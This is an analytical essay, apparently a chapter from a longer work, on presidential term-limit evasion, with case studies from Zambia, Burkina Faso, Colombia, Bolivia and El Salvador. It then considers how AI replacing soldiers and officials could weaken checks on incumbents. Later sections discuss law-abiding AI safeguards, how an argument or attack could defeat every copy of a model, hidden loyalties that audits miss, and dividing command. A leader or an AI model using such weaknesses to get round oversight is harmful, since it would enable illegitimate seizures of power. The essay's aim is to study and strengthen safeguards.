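*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers every country that had presidential term limits at any time after 2000. It found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term was due to end by August 2018, and 60 attempts to get round the limit. Six of the 60 were meant to help a former or future president.

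They report that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. Sixty of 234 presidents is only 26 percent, so the one-third figure presumably leaves out those who lost office before their term ended.

| Method | Attempts | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Write a new constitution and start counting terms again | 5 | 5 | 0 |
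| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Postpone the election | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 20 |

No president in the study simply ignored the constitution. Of the 60 attempts, 46 came from leaders who had first won power in democratic elections. At least one attempt labeled as having "succeeded" did not keep the leader in office. Senegal's Constitutional Council let President Abdoulaye Wade run for a third term in 2012 because his first had begun before the current constitution took effect, but he lost the election.

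Qi's newer count of leaders who tried to outstay their terms contains 19 failures in 79 years, while Versteeg and colleagues found 20 in less than 19 years. Failed attempts, especially old ones, are easy to miss, so Qi's 77 percent success rate is probably too high. The 67 percent in the table is likely closer to the true rate for this century.

### What stopped the failures

Popular resistance stopped 12 of the 15 failed amendments, the president's own party stopped two, and a court stopped one, according to Versteeg and colleagues. They conclude that opponents of a president who wants to stay in office should build broad coalitions and organize protests instead of relying on judges.

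One persuasive explanation for the power of protest is that presidents can overestimate their popularity in countries where criticism is risky, because people hide their opinions. An attack on a term limit then gives students, churches, unions and rival parties one clear thing to oppose together. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had a majority in both chambers and the support of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. After the Senate passed an amendment allowing re-election, protesters set fire to part of the Congress building, and one protester died in clashes with police. Cartes gave up his plan in a letter to the Archbishop of Asunción.

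But their method favours this conclusion. When a president made no formal proposal, they looked at whether he had taken concrete steps and whether the idea had caused social unrest. They could therefore have missed a plan that party elders quietly blocked, but would have counted one that caused street protests. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay but said he never tried because he knew he would fail. He isn't among the 60, and nobody knows how many others like him are missing.

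The category of popular resistance also seems to include cases in which soldiers finally removed the leader. The army forced out the presidents of Burkina Faso in 2014 and Niger in 2010. Versteeg and colleagues discuss military intervention as a separate cause, but the 12, two and one already add up to 15, which leaves no cases for a separate military category.

The change a president seeks to his term limit is a good sign of how strong he is. All 16 amendments that proposed abolishing limits passed, while 11 of the 15 that proposed one more term failed. One more term is hardly a harder request to grant, but the presidents who make it are those who doubt they can abolish the limit, and others can stop them.

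### Zambia, Nigeria and Malawi

Frederick Chiluba's second and last term as Zambia's president ended in 2001. His supporters ran an aggressive and sometimes violent campaign for a third, while he avoided saying what he wanted. Senior members of his party, including his vice-president and several ministers, opposed it, and he expelled them. Officials had drafted a bill, but the day before it was due in parliament, Chiluba saw that the bill might fail and withdrew his support.

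Chiluba chose Levy Mwanawasa as his party's candidate. Mwanawasa won, and within a year he asked parliament to lift Chiluba's immunity so that prosecutors could charge him with corruption.

In Nigeria, President Olusegun Obasanjo's second term was due to end in May 2007. His allies included a third term in a package of more than a hundred constitutional amendments, although he never openly asked for it. On 16 May 2006 the Senate refused to give the bill a second reading. Obasanjo's party held more than two-thirds of the seats, so the amendment could have passed the Senate if the party's senators had voted together. Many northern politicians expected the presidency to return to the north after eight years under a southerner, and Vice-President Atiku Abubakar wanted to be president himself. Television stations broadcast the debate live, which made it harder for senators to change sides quietly.

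Versteeg and colleagues classify Zambia and Nigeria as the two attempts that failed because of the president's party. Malawi, which they present as a case of popular resistance, looks similar. President Bakili Muluzi bribed influential politicians, sent his party's youth militia to intimidate opponents, and in July 2002 came within three votes of the two-thirds majority he needed to abolish the term limit. Eight members of his own party, enough to have changed the result, campaigned and voted against the bill. Students, churches and foreign donors also opposed Muluzi, and their pressure may have encouraged the eight, so the party's role can't be fully separated from the public's. When he tried again for a single extra term, other parties deserted him and the bill never left committee. Muluzi therefore failed both to abolish the limit and to extend it by one term, which suggests that the study's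 finding that every bid to abolish limits succeeded depends partly on how it coded cases like his.

### Burkina Faso, 2014

Blaise Compaoré took power in Burkina Faso in a 1987 coup. His allies removed the presidential term limit in 1997. After parliament restored it in 2000, he argued successfully that it did not apply to his earlier terms, and he won re-election in 2005 and 2010. By 2014 he needed another amendment to run again.

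In Burkina Faso, President Blaise Compaoré's party seemed strong enough to pass a constitutional amendment extending his term limit in parliament, without a referendum. But in January 2014 several prominent allies left and founded their own party. In October, as parliament prepared to vote, tens of thousands of people protested in the capital, and some burned down the parliament building. The army then made Compaoré resign. Roch Marc Kaboré, one of the allies who had left in January, won the presidential election the following year.

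Protest was probably essential here, because the government still expected to win the vote on the day the building burned. But the defections nine months earlier had given the opposition experienced leaders and a likely next president, and had shown soldiers and officials that Compaoré's side was breaking up. The order of events fits the view that a split in the ruling group makes mass protest more dangerous to a president, though one case can't establish it.

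### Courts that said no

In Colombia, Álvaro Uribe had already amended the constitution to win a second term, and the Constitutional Court had allowed it in 2005. The judges reasoned that voters would still choose freely and that the bodies supervising the president would keep their full authority. Congress later approved a referendum on a third term, when some reports put Uribe's approval rating at 90 percent.

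On 26 February 2010 the court struck the referendum down on two grounds. By seven votes to two, it found serious faults in the procedure. The organizers had overspent on collecting signatures, and Congress had changed the question that citizens signed. By five votes to four, it also held that a third term would replace the constitution rather than amend it, and only a constituent assembly may replace it. The court was concerned partly that a president who stayed so long could appoint too many of the officials meant to check him.

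Uribe accepted the ruling and left office. His opponents had mostly kept to lawsuits and elections, as Gamboa emphasizes, so he could hardly claim to be defending the state against a coup. His former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, won the election that year with his support, so Uribe's party and voters kept the presidency and had much less to lose by obeying the ruling than by defying it.

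Versteeg and colleagues found no other national court that ended a leader's attempt to stay past their term. In Niger, President Mamadou Tandja wanted a referendum in 2009 to give him three more years, but the Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution did not allow the term limit to be amended. Tandja dissolved parliament, replaced the judges and took emergency powers. He then held the referendum, which passed with a reported 90 percent of the vote while the opposition boycotted it. The ruling strengthened the case against Tandja, but it was soldiers who overthrew him in February 2010, after months of protests and cuts in foreign aid.

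In 2024, after the study's data end, Senegal became the second case in which judges stopped a leader from staying past his term. President Macky Sall had announced in July 2023, after deadly protests, that he would not seek a third term. On 3 February 2024, he cancelled the election to replace him, which was three weeks away, citing a dispute over how the Constitutional Council had approved candidates. Two days later, after gendarmes removed opposition members from the chamber, the National Assembly moved the vote to December and kept Sall in office until then.

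The Constitutional Council annulled the postponement on 15 February. When a national dialogue then proposed 2 June, the Council rejected that date too, because Sall's term ended on 2 April. Senegalese voted on 24 March and elected Bassirou Diomaye Faye, who had left prison ten days earlier.

Sall gave way partly because he had already promised to leave and had no war to justify a delay. The successful postponements in the earlier study were in Angola, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where real instability made the excuse more believable. Protests and foreign criticism also pressed him to accept the ruling. The Council helped by stating exactly which date was too late for the election.

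### Courts that said yes

Courts helped leaders in some way in 12 of the 40 successful evasions of term limits that Versteeg and colleagues recorded (30 percent). When presidents claimed that a new constitution had wiped out their earlier terms, judges endorsed the argument in five of eight cases.

In 2013, Bolivia's judges let Evo Morales run for a third term, which he won the following year. In February 2016 he asked voters to allow a fourth and narrowly lost. His party turned to the Plurinational Constitutional Tribunal, which abolished the limit in November 2017. The judges held that term limits violated the right to take part in politics under the American Convention on Human Rights, which in their view outranked the constitution. They also argued that the constitution's drafters had wanted unlimited re-election and accepted a limit only as a compromise, although the limit appears in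 four articles. By that reasoning, a court could discard almost any clause that the drafters had bargained over.

Bolivians elect the Tribunal's members, but only from candidates approved by two-thirds of the legislature, which Morales's party controlled. Versteeg and colleagues hoped that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which no single president controls, might correct such rulings. In 2021 the court advised that unlimited re-election is not a human right. By then, the 2017 ruling had already let Morales run in the 2019 election, whose disputed result forced him out.

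El Salvador's ruling party took control of the judges more directly. On 1 May 2021, in its first session, a new legislature with a two-thirds majority for President Bukele's party dismissed all five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber, which had ruled against him in 2020, and named replacements. In September the new judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term if he stepped aside six months before it began, despite several articles of the constitution that forbade a second consecutive term. He stepped aside and won in February 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote.

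Bukele's party then changed the constitution itself. Until January 2025, an amendment needed the approval of two successive legislatures, with an election in between. The party amended that rule to require only a three-quarters vote in a single legislature. On 31 July 2025 it used the new procedure to allow unlimited re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and abolish the run-off. It also moved the end of Bukele's current term from 2029 to 2027, so that he can stand again sooner.

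### When judges resist

No study in this literature tests when courts resist, but the cases suggest that judges are more likely to rule against a president if he didn't control their appointment, if his supporters have another candidate who could win, and if his party is divided.

| Ruling | How the judges got their posts | The president's party | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 2010 | The Senate elected them to single eight-year terms from lists drawn up by the president and two high courts | Backed a third term, but had a strong candidate ready | Blocked Uribe |
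| Senegal, 2024 | The president appointed them to single six-year terms | Divided over its candidate | Blocked Sall's delay |
| Bolivia, 2017 | Voters elected them from a list the ruling party controlled | United behind Morales | Let Morales run |
| El Salvador, 2021 | The ruling party had installed them four months earlier | United behind Bukele | Let Bukele run |

Independent appointment helps to explain three of the four rulings, but not the one in Senegal, where Sall had appointed the judges who stopped him. Their terms could not be renewed and he was leaving anyway, so they could expect no favours from him. The state of the ruling party fits all four rulings a little better. It also helps to explain Bolivia's next reversal. In December 2023 the Tribunal, with different members, ruled that nobody may serve more than two terms, which counted against Morales. By then his party had split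 between him and his successor, President Luis Arce, and the ruling suited Arce.

Four cases chosen with the outcome already known are weak evidence. A divided party also often has another candidate because it is divided. Fear can outweigh all three conditions. In 2015, the vice-president of Burundi's Constitutional Court fled the country, citing death threats, shortly before the court allowed President Pierre Nkurunziza a third term.

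### Rivals inside the ruling party

Judges who resist a president have little to gain personally and may lose their posts. The president's ambitious colleagues have more reason to resist, even if they don't care about democracy, because each of them loses a chance at the top job if he stays. Versteeg and colleagues note that ruling parties often have to share power among factions, regions or ethnic groups, and that politicians who see no prospect of promotion may leave. With term limits, these politicians know when their turn could come, which is one reason even dictatorships keep the limits.

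Rivals in the president's party also control votes the president needs. A constitutional amendment usually requires a supermajority, so a fairly small group of defectors can stop it, as in Malawi. Judges can't prevent a united party from replacing them, as El Salvador's ruling party did. A court's ability to rule against the president therefore depends partly on whether the president's own legislators will vote to remove its judges. This is the main reason to think rivals matter more than judges, even though the study attributes only two of the failed attempts to a president's party.

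Colombia is the clearest case of a leader being stopped without defections among his allies. Uribe's allies in Congress voted for the referendum on a third term, and the court blocked it without their help. Rivals can also be bought, expelled or frightened, and some want the same powers for themselves. They tend to wait until the president looks weak, so their defection is partly a result of public anger.

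The ambition of senior politicians in the ruling party also explains why picking a successor they can control is the least successful way for leaders to keep power past their term. In Kenya in 2002, President Daniel arap Moi picked the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". The senior politicians Moi had passed over left the party, joined the opposition and won the election. Russia is the exception, because Dmitry Medvedev gave the presidency back to Putin in 2012. Medvedev had never held elected office and owed his victory to Putin's endorsement, so he had no following of his own to use against Putin.

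*Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau 2020) argues that would-be autocrats obey a term limit more readily if it lets them return after a term out of office, and that other political forces can grow stronger in the meantime. A ban on consecutive terms may therefore protect democracy better than a lifetime ban after two terms, like the one in the United States. The Russian case complicates this proposal because the break gives rivals an opening only if the replacement wants to keep the job, and Putin made sure that his replacement did not want to keep it.

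## Which checks would hold if AI did the work of soldiers and officials

The third premise is that checks on incumbents would weaken once AI could replace the people incumbents depend on. How much they would weaken depends on what each veto player can withhold. If soldiers refuse to leave their barracks, robots might one day do their work instead. But a president who needs senators' votes for a third term can't get them from a machine, as long as those votes still count.

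### Soldiers, police and civil servants

Most of the soldiers and police who thwarted self-coups did less than they were ordered to do. Troops in Seoul moved slowly, and part of Guatemala's army would not back Serrano. Holding back is enough when the president has nobody else to send. If robots could surround a parliament, soldiers who disapproved would have to stop them. That would be far harder for an officer than holding back, and it could mean fighting the president's forces.

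The same change would affect civil servants, probably sooner, because they do much of their work at a desk. An official who dislikes a decree can currently delay it, interpret it narrowly or leak it. If AI drafted the dismissal letters and ran the travel bans, the official would have to sabotage the system to get the same result.

Civil servants are a weaker check than this suggests, even without AI. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the personnel office blocked the company's chatbot, Claude, at once, State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything "ASAP", and about ten agencies had begun to cut the company off within roughly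 a week. Some others took no action or only interim measures. The episode shows how quickly a bureaucracy can carry out an order that looks routine, but it is weak evidence of how officials would respond to a self-coup, because switching off a chatbot is a small matter compared with arresting legislators.

Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would also remove witnesses. Brazilian prosecutors relied on two commanders who described their meetings with Bolsonaro, and a Korean colonel testified about the order to drag lawmakers out. AI systems can keep more complete records than people, but a president who controlled the systems might control the records too.

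### Rulings and votes that nobody carries out

Judges and legislators could still refuse to give a president a legally valid decision, and AI could not replace them, because it can write a judgment but can't give it legal force. Their decisions stop a president only if other people act on them, though. Human officers can use a ruling to protect themselves when they refuse an order, and they can expect other officers to do the same. Software that puts the president's orders first has no career to protect and doesn't need to guess what other units will do, so a ruling would not change its behavior unless its designers had provided for that.

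Military AI could be designed to stop whenever a named court ruled against an order. Every unit would then stop at once, without the days of hesitation that Guatemala's army went through. Depending on this design decision, a court could have much more power over an automated army than over a human one, or almost none. Judges don't normally take part in such decisions.

Legislatures usually approve the money for an army's equipment, so they can attach conditions before the machines that would replace soldiers are built.

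### Rivals, voters, protesters and foreign governments

Ambitious colleagues check a president because they want his job, not by withholding labour, so AI can't replace them. Nigerian senators and Malawian legislators blocked third terms with their votes, and in Kenya the politicians whom Moi passed over beat his chosen successor at the polls. But legislators' votes matter only while the president needs them. If the army obeyed him regardless, he could dismiss the legislature and his rivals there would lose their power, so their best chance to stop him is before the army is automated.

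PiS in Poland and Orbán in Hungary both left office after losing elections. Elections need many people to staff polling stations and count ballots, and AI could do much of that work. The count is safer if people the government doesn't employ check it. In Venezuela in 2024, the opposition's copies of the tally sheets showed that Maduro had lost, but he stayed in power because his allies controlled the electoral authority and the courts.

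AI would weaken some effects of protest more than others. A crowd can stop a self-coup because soldiers are reluctant to hurt people, but robots would have no such reluctance. Strikes impose economic costs, and Davidson and colleagues expect that AI workers could make them ineffective. Governments can sometimes defeat a strike without AI, as Chávez did with the oil workers. Protest also shows the president's allies that he is losing support. It would still do this after automation, but with little effect if he no longer needed allies.

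Foreign governments withhold money, trade and recognition, and in Gambia neighbouring states sent troops. A president's AI can't supply any of these, although income from AI could make him less dependent on aid. Outside pressure has a greater weakness, which is that it works mainly on small or poor countries. The countries most likely to have the strongest AI are the United States and China, and no coalition of neighbours will invade either of them. Davidson and colleagues add that rapid AI progress could make the leading country so dominant that no one outside it could reverse a successful coup there.

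| Veto player | What refusal consisted of | What it withheld | Could AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Staying in barracks, moving slowly, declining an order | Their own force | Yes, once robots can hold buildings and control crowds |
| Civil servants | Delay, leaks, resignation | Administrative work | Much of it, probably before soldiers' work |
| Courts | Declaring an act unlawful | A valid ruling | No, but it could replace those who enforce the ruling |
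| Legislature | Rejecting a bill, ending martial law, impeaching | Valid votes and money | No, but it could replace those who enforce the vote |
| Ruling party | Defecting, backing another candidate | Votes the leader needs | No, while the leader still needs votes |
| Voters | Electing someone else | Consent to another term | No, but it could replace those who count the votes |
| Protesters and strikers | Filling the streets, stopping work | Labour and public support | The labour, but not the support |
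| Foreign governments | Cutting aid or trade, rarely sending troops | Money, recognition, outside force | No, but AI income could replace some of the money |

AI can't replace the veto players in the four rows for courts, legislature, ruling party and voters. But their refusals work only if people obey them, and an automated army could replace those people. The premise therefore holds most clearly for sudden self-coups. Aggrandizement proceeds by votes, rulings and elections, so AI soldiers would affect it mainly at the end, when a leader who has lost has to decide whether to leave office.

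### Reasons to expect the checks to survive

AI would also help the people who oppose presidents. Backsliding governments have hidden harmful clauses in long bills, and cheap AI legal analysis could find those clauses the day the government publishes the bill. A judge on call with good AI assistance might tell an officer within an hour whether a doubtful order is legal, soon enough even for an attempt as short as Yoon's. Journalists could use AI to check thousands of vote tally sheets overnight.

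These gains help most where a check failed for lack of information or time. Better analysis can't make up for a lack of votes or for police who disobey orders. Hungary's opposition, for example, knew what Fidesz was doing to the courts but lacked the votes to prevent it.

Another reason for hope is that automation will be partial for a long time. Armies will keep human soldiers, and machines will need people to maintain them. But partial automation would still help a president seize power, though it would help him much less to keep it. Bukele interrupted El Salvador's legislature with about 50 armed men. An army of 100,000 that replaced one percent of its strength with robots would have 1,000 of them, more than enough to close a parliament if they are capable enough. They could not govern a country against the will of the other 99,000 soldiers, so the president would still need the rest of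 the army to stand aside.

Officials can also refuse to adopt the technology. Armies buy equipment slowly, and generals have reasons to distrust a weapon that might obey someone else. Adoption may be the last stage at which human refusal matters as much as it does now. But officials would face a series of purchases, each with a reasonable case based on cost, safety or competition with China, so an officer who objected could not point to an illegal order. Opposition parties have a similar problem when they face a series of laws that each look defensible.

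### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone break it, including by taking part in a coup. Developers would write this rule into the model spec, the document that describes how their AI should behave and that they use in training. If this worked, the AI's refusal would replace the soldier's as a check on a coup.

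An AI system that followed the law could have refused Castillo's order as readily as Peru's generals did, because the order broke a rule so simple that they applied it without a judge. Yoon's declaration of martial law would have been harder to assess, because a South Korean president may declare it and the Assembly had not yet voted to end it. A system that obeyed every order not yet clearly illegal might have sealed the chamber before anyone could vote, since developers don't normally design machines to be as slow as the soldiers in Seoul were.

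A narrower rule would have worked better in Seoul. A military AI system could refuse to keep legislators out of their chamber under any circumstances, without judging whether martial law was justified. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how AI should interpret the law when the parties' claims contradict each other, and that some steps towards a coup are legal and need a separate ban.

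A rule requiring AI systems to obey the law would do little against aggrandizement. In El Salvador, a law-abiding system would have accepted the replacement judges' ruling that let Bukele run again. It might even enforce a captured court's decisions more reliably than police officers who had doubts.

Another weakness is that copies of one model given the same order will tend to respond alike, whereas some human soldiers will refuse and others won't, and a president can't be sure which. If the model's safeguard works, every copy refuses, but an argument or a software attack that gets past one copy could get past them all. Davidson and colleagues therefore want independent groups to test the systems in many scenarios, and developers to log use and review it later. They note that later review helps mainly when a plotter needs many bad responses, and that in the military one might be enough.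 They conclude that armies should not deploy such systems until they are far more robust than those of 2025.

### Dividing the command

Another proposal is to limit how much military AI any one person can direct. Orders would either pass through several officials in the ordinary hierarchy or need approval from several high-ranking ones, and judges might also have a veto. This would put people back into the chain of command at a few of the points where automation removes them.

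The strength of a rule requiring several officials to approve an order depends on who appoints them. Suppose an illegal order needs three approvals and each official has a 30 percent chance of approving it. If they decide independently, the order has a less than 3 percent chance of getting through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the president has chosen all three for their loyalty and each has a 90 percent chance of approving it, that chance rises to 73 percent. The rule works best if a different body appoints at least one of the officials, so it makes sense to include a judge or someone the legislature selects.

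The limit would also have to be low, since a small loyal force can be enough to seize power if the rest stand aside. Armies want fast, unified command in wartime, and a president could cite this to get the approvals suspended. Emergency exceptions would be the most useful part of the system to someone planning a self-coup, since most self-coups begin with a declared emergency.

### Access for legislatures and courts

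Davidson and colleagues want developers to share strong AI for strategy and general intellectual work with the public. If that is too dangerous, they would still give it to auditors, oversight bodies and both the executive and legislative branches. They also want legislatures to build up technical staff. A legislature with its own experts and AI could examine a military system before paying for it, and ask whom the system would obey if the president and a court disagreed.

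This would help most against open loyalty, because the government has to produce the documents that contain the answer. Hidden loyalty is harder to detect. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team that could only question a model failed to find the objective its trainers had hidden in it. They therefore recommend that auditors get access to the model's internal workings, the training data and, ideally, the training code.

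Legislators would depend on companies and the executive for such access, which makes it easy to obstruct. In the autumn of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*, Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests. This doesn't forbid contractors to answer, but it gives the White House early notice of what Congress is asking and a say in how they respond. A statutory duty to report would be harder to influence. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

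### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An automated army would also depend on the companies that supply its AI. The leaders in the historical cases did not face suppliers who could veto their plans, so the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what a supplier can refuse.

The Pentagon had used a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy had always barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, and the company gave up most of them but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

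On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reported the chief executive's reply that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. Trump and Hegseth announced their bans on the day of the deadline. Hegseth never used the Act against the company, so the dispute left open whether a president can force an unwilling developer to supply a model.

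Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in contracts, so they gave the company little control. It could not enforce them by technical means, see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Unlike a soldier who receives an illegal order, Anthropic would probably not have known if officials had used Claude to watch Americans in secret.

In practice, Anthropic could only decline to sign, and the Pentagon had alternatives. Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over his department. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In January, Hegseth had already instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so he could set the terms for every supplier at once.

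Still, the refusal had some effect. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan account that draws on CNBC's reporting, reports that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Other agencies soon began to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. A company whose model others can't match has leverage until a substitute arrives, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

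Neither side has won in court. The California ruling also blocked the wider bans, but it called the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case it had lost there, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. On 20 November the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon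 didn't use Claude for "war activities".

If the Washington ruling stands, it could leave suppliers little room to set limits on military AI. The majority stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, and held that the company's good intentions made no difference. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Under the majority's reading, a supplier can put limits in a contract, but it can't see whether they are followed, or it can build them into the model, which may justify excluding it. Congress could remove the problem by requiring all military AI to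 refuse certain requests.

### Whether a company should have a veto

The dispute does not show that the Pentagon wanted to break the law. According to WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The disagreement was over who should decide which uses to allow. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a vendor the military relies on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

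The argument has merit because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company that approved military operations one at a time would hold the kind of power that makes company heads dangerous. Michael claimed that in December 2025 Anthropic suggested the Pentagon call it for exceptions in real time. Anthropic denied ever wanting a part in operational decisions and said its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Fixed limits that a supplier publishes in advance are easier to defend than case-by-case permission, because legislators can debate them and the company can't use them to choose among missions.

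A supplier's refusal also depends partly on its staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Engineers who are hard to replace can press their company to refuse a contract. They would lose much of that influence if AI took over AI development, as Davidson and colleagues expect, and the decision would then rest with a few executives.

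### Several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues also want armies to use AI systems from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems can't spread through the whole force. They warn that this safeguard fails if the suppliers all use one company's AI to build their products.

Having several AI suppliers can make it easier for a president to abuse power, because a company that can be replaced can't block an improper demand on its own. Suppose each company would refuse such a demand with a probability of one half, independently of the others. A president with only one possible supplier would be blocked half the time. With four, the president would be blocked only if all of them refused, which would happen about 6 percent of the time. Competition protects the state against a disloyal company, but it also weakens each company's ability to resist the state.

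The two aims are compatible if the same limits bind every supplier. If a law barred all military AI from obstructing the legislature, the president could not escape that limit by switching suppliers. An agreement among the companies might do the same, but OpenAI's deal suggests that each would be tempted to take a contract the others had turned down. This check therefore also depends on the legislature.

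### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. This objection is stronger against safeguards on presidents than against safeguards on companies, since a president can change procurement rules and dismiss the officials who enforce them. Davidson and colleagues reply that other powerful people would resist some removals, that cheap and well-justified safeguards are harder to attack, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

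The last reply fits the earlier calculation of the odds a leader needs before a self-coup is worth trying. If a leader has as much to lose as to gain, a safeguard that cuts his chance of success from 60 to 40 percent deters him, even though an attempt would still succeed 40 percent of the time. A leader who expects prison anyway would still try. Removable safeguards are therefore much more useful against opportunists than against desperate presidents such as Serrano and Castillo, though desperate leaders also tend to be weak.

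Davidson and colleagues also appeal to the veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose rules as if they didn't know what position they would hold. Nobody who might end up under someone else's AI army should want one to be possible. The argument gives a sitting president little reason to object to such an army, because he already knows his position. It applies better to legislators, who don't know who will be president in ten years. It applies best to ambitious members of the president's own party, because a president with a personally loyal army would never have to give up the office to them.

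These people need time to act, and the technology may give them some. According to the California court's findings, developers can't update a Claude model like ordinary software. They have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Even removing Claude was a months-long task. A president who inherited an army of law-abiding machines couldn't make them loyal to him on the night of a self-coup, unless he could hack them or had a compliant model ready. He would have to start well beforehand, through contracts, budgets and appointments that courts, legislators and rivals could see. They might not recognize those steps as preparation for a self-coup, or have the votes to stop them. Oppositions in Hungary and Venezuela faced the same problem.
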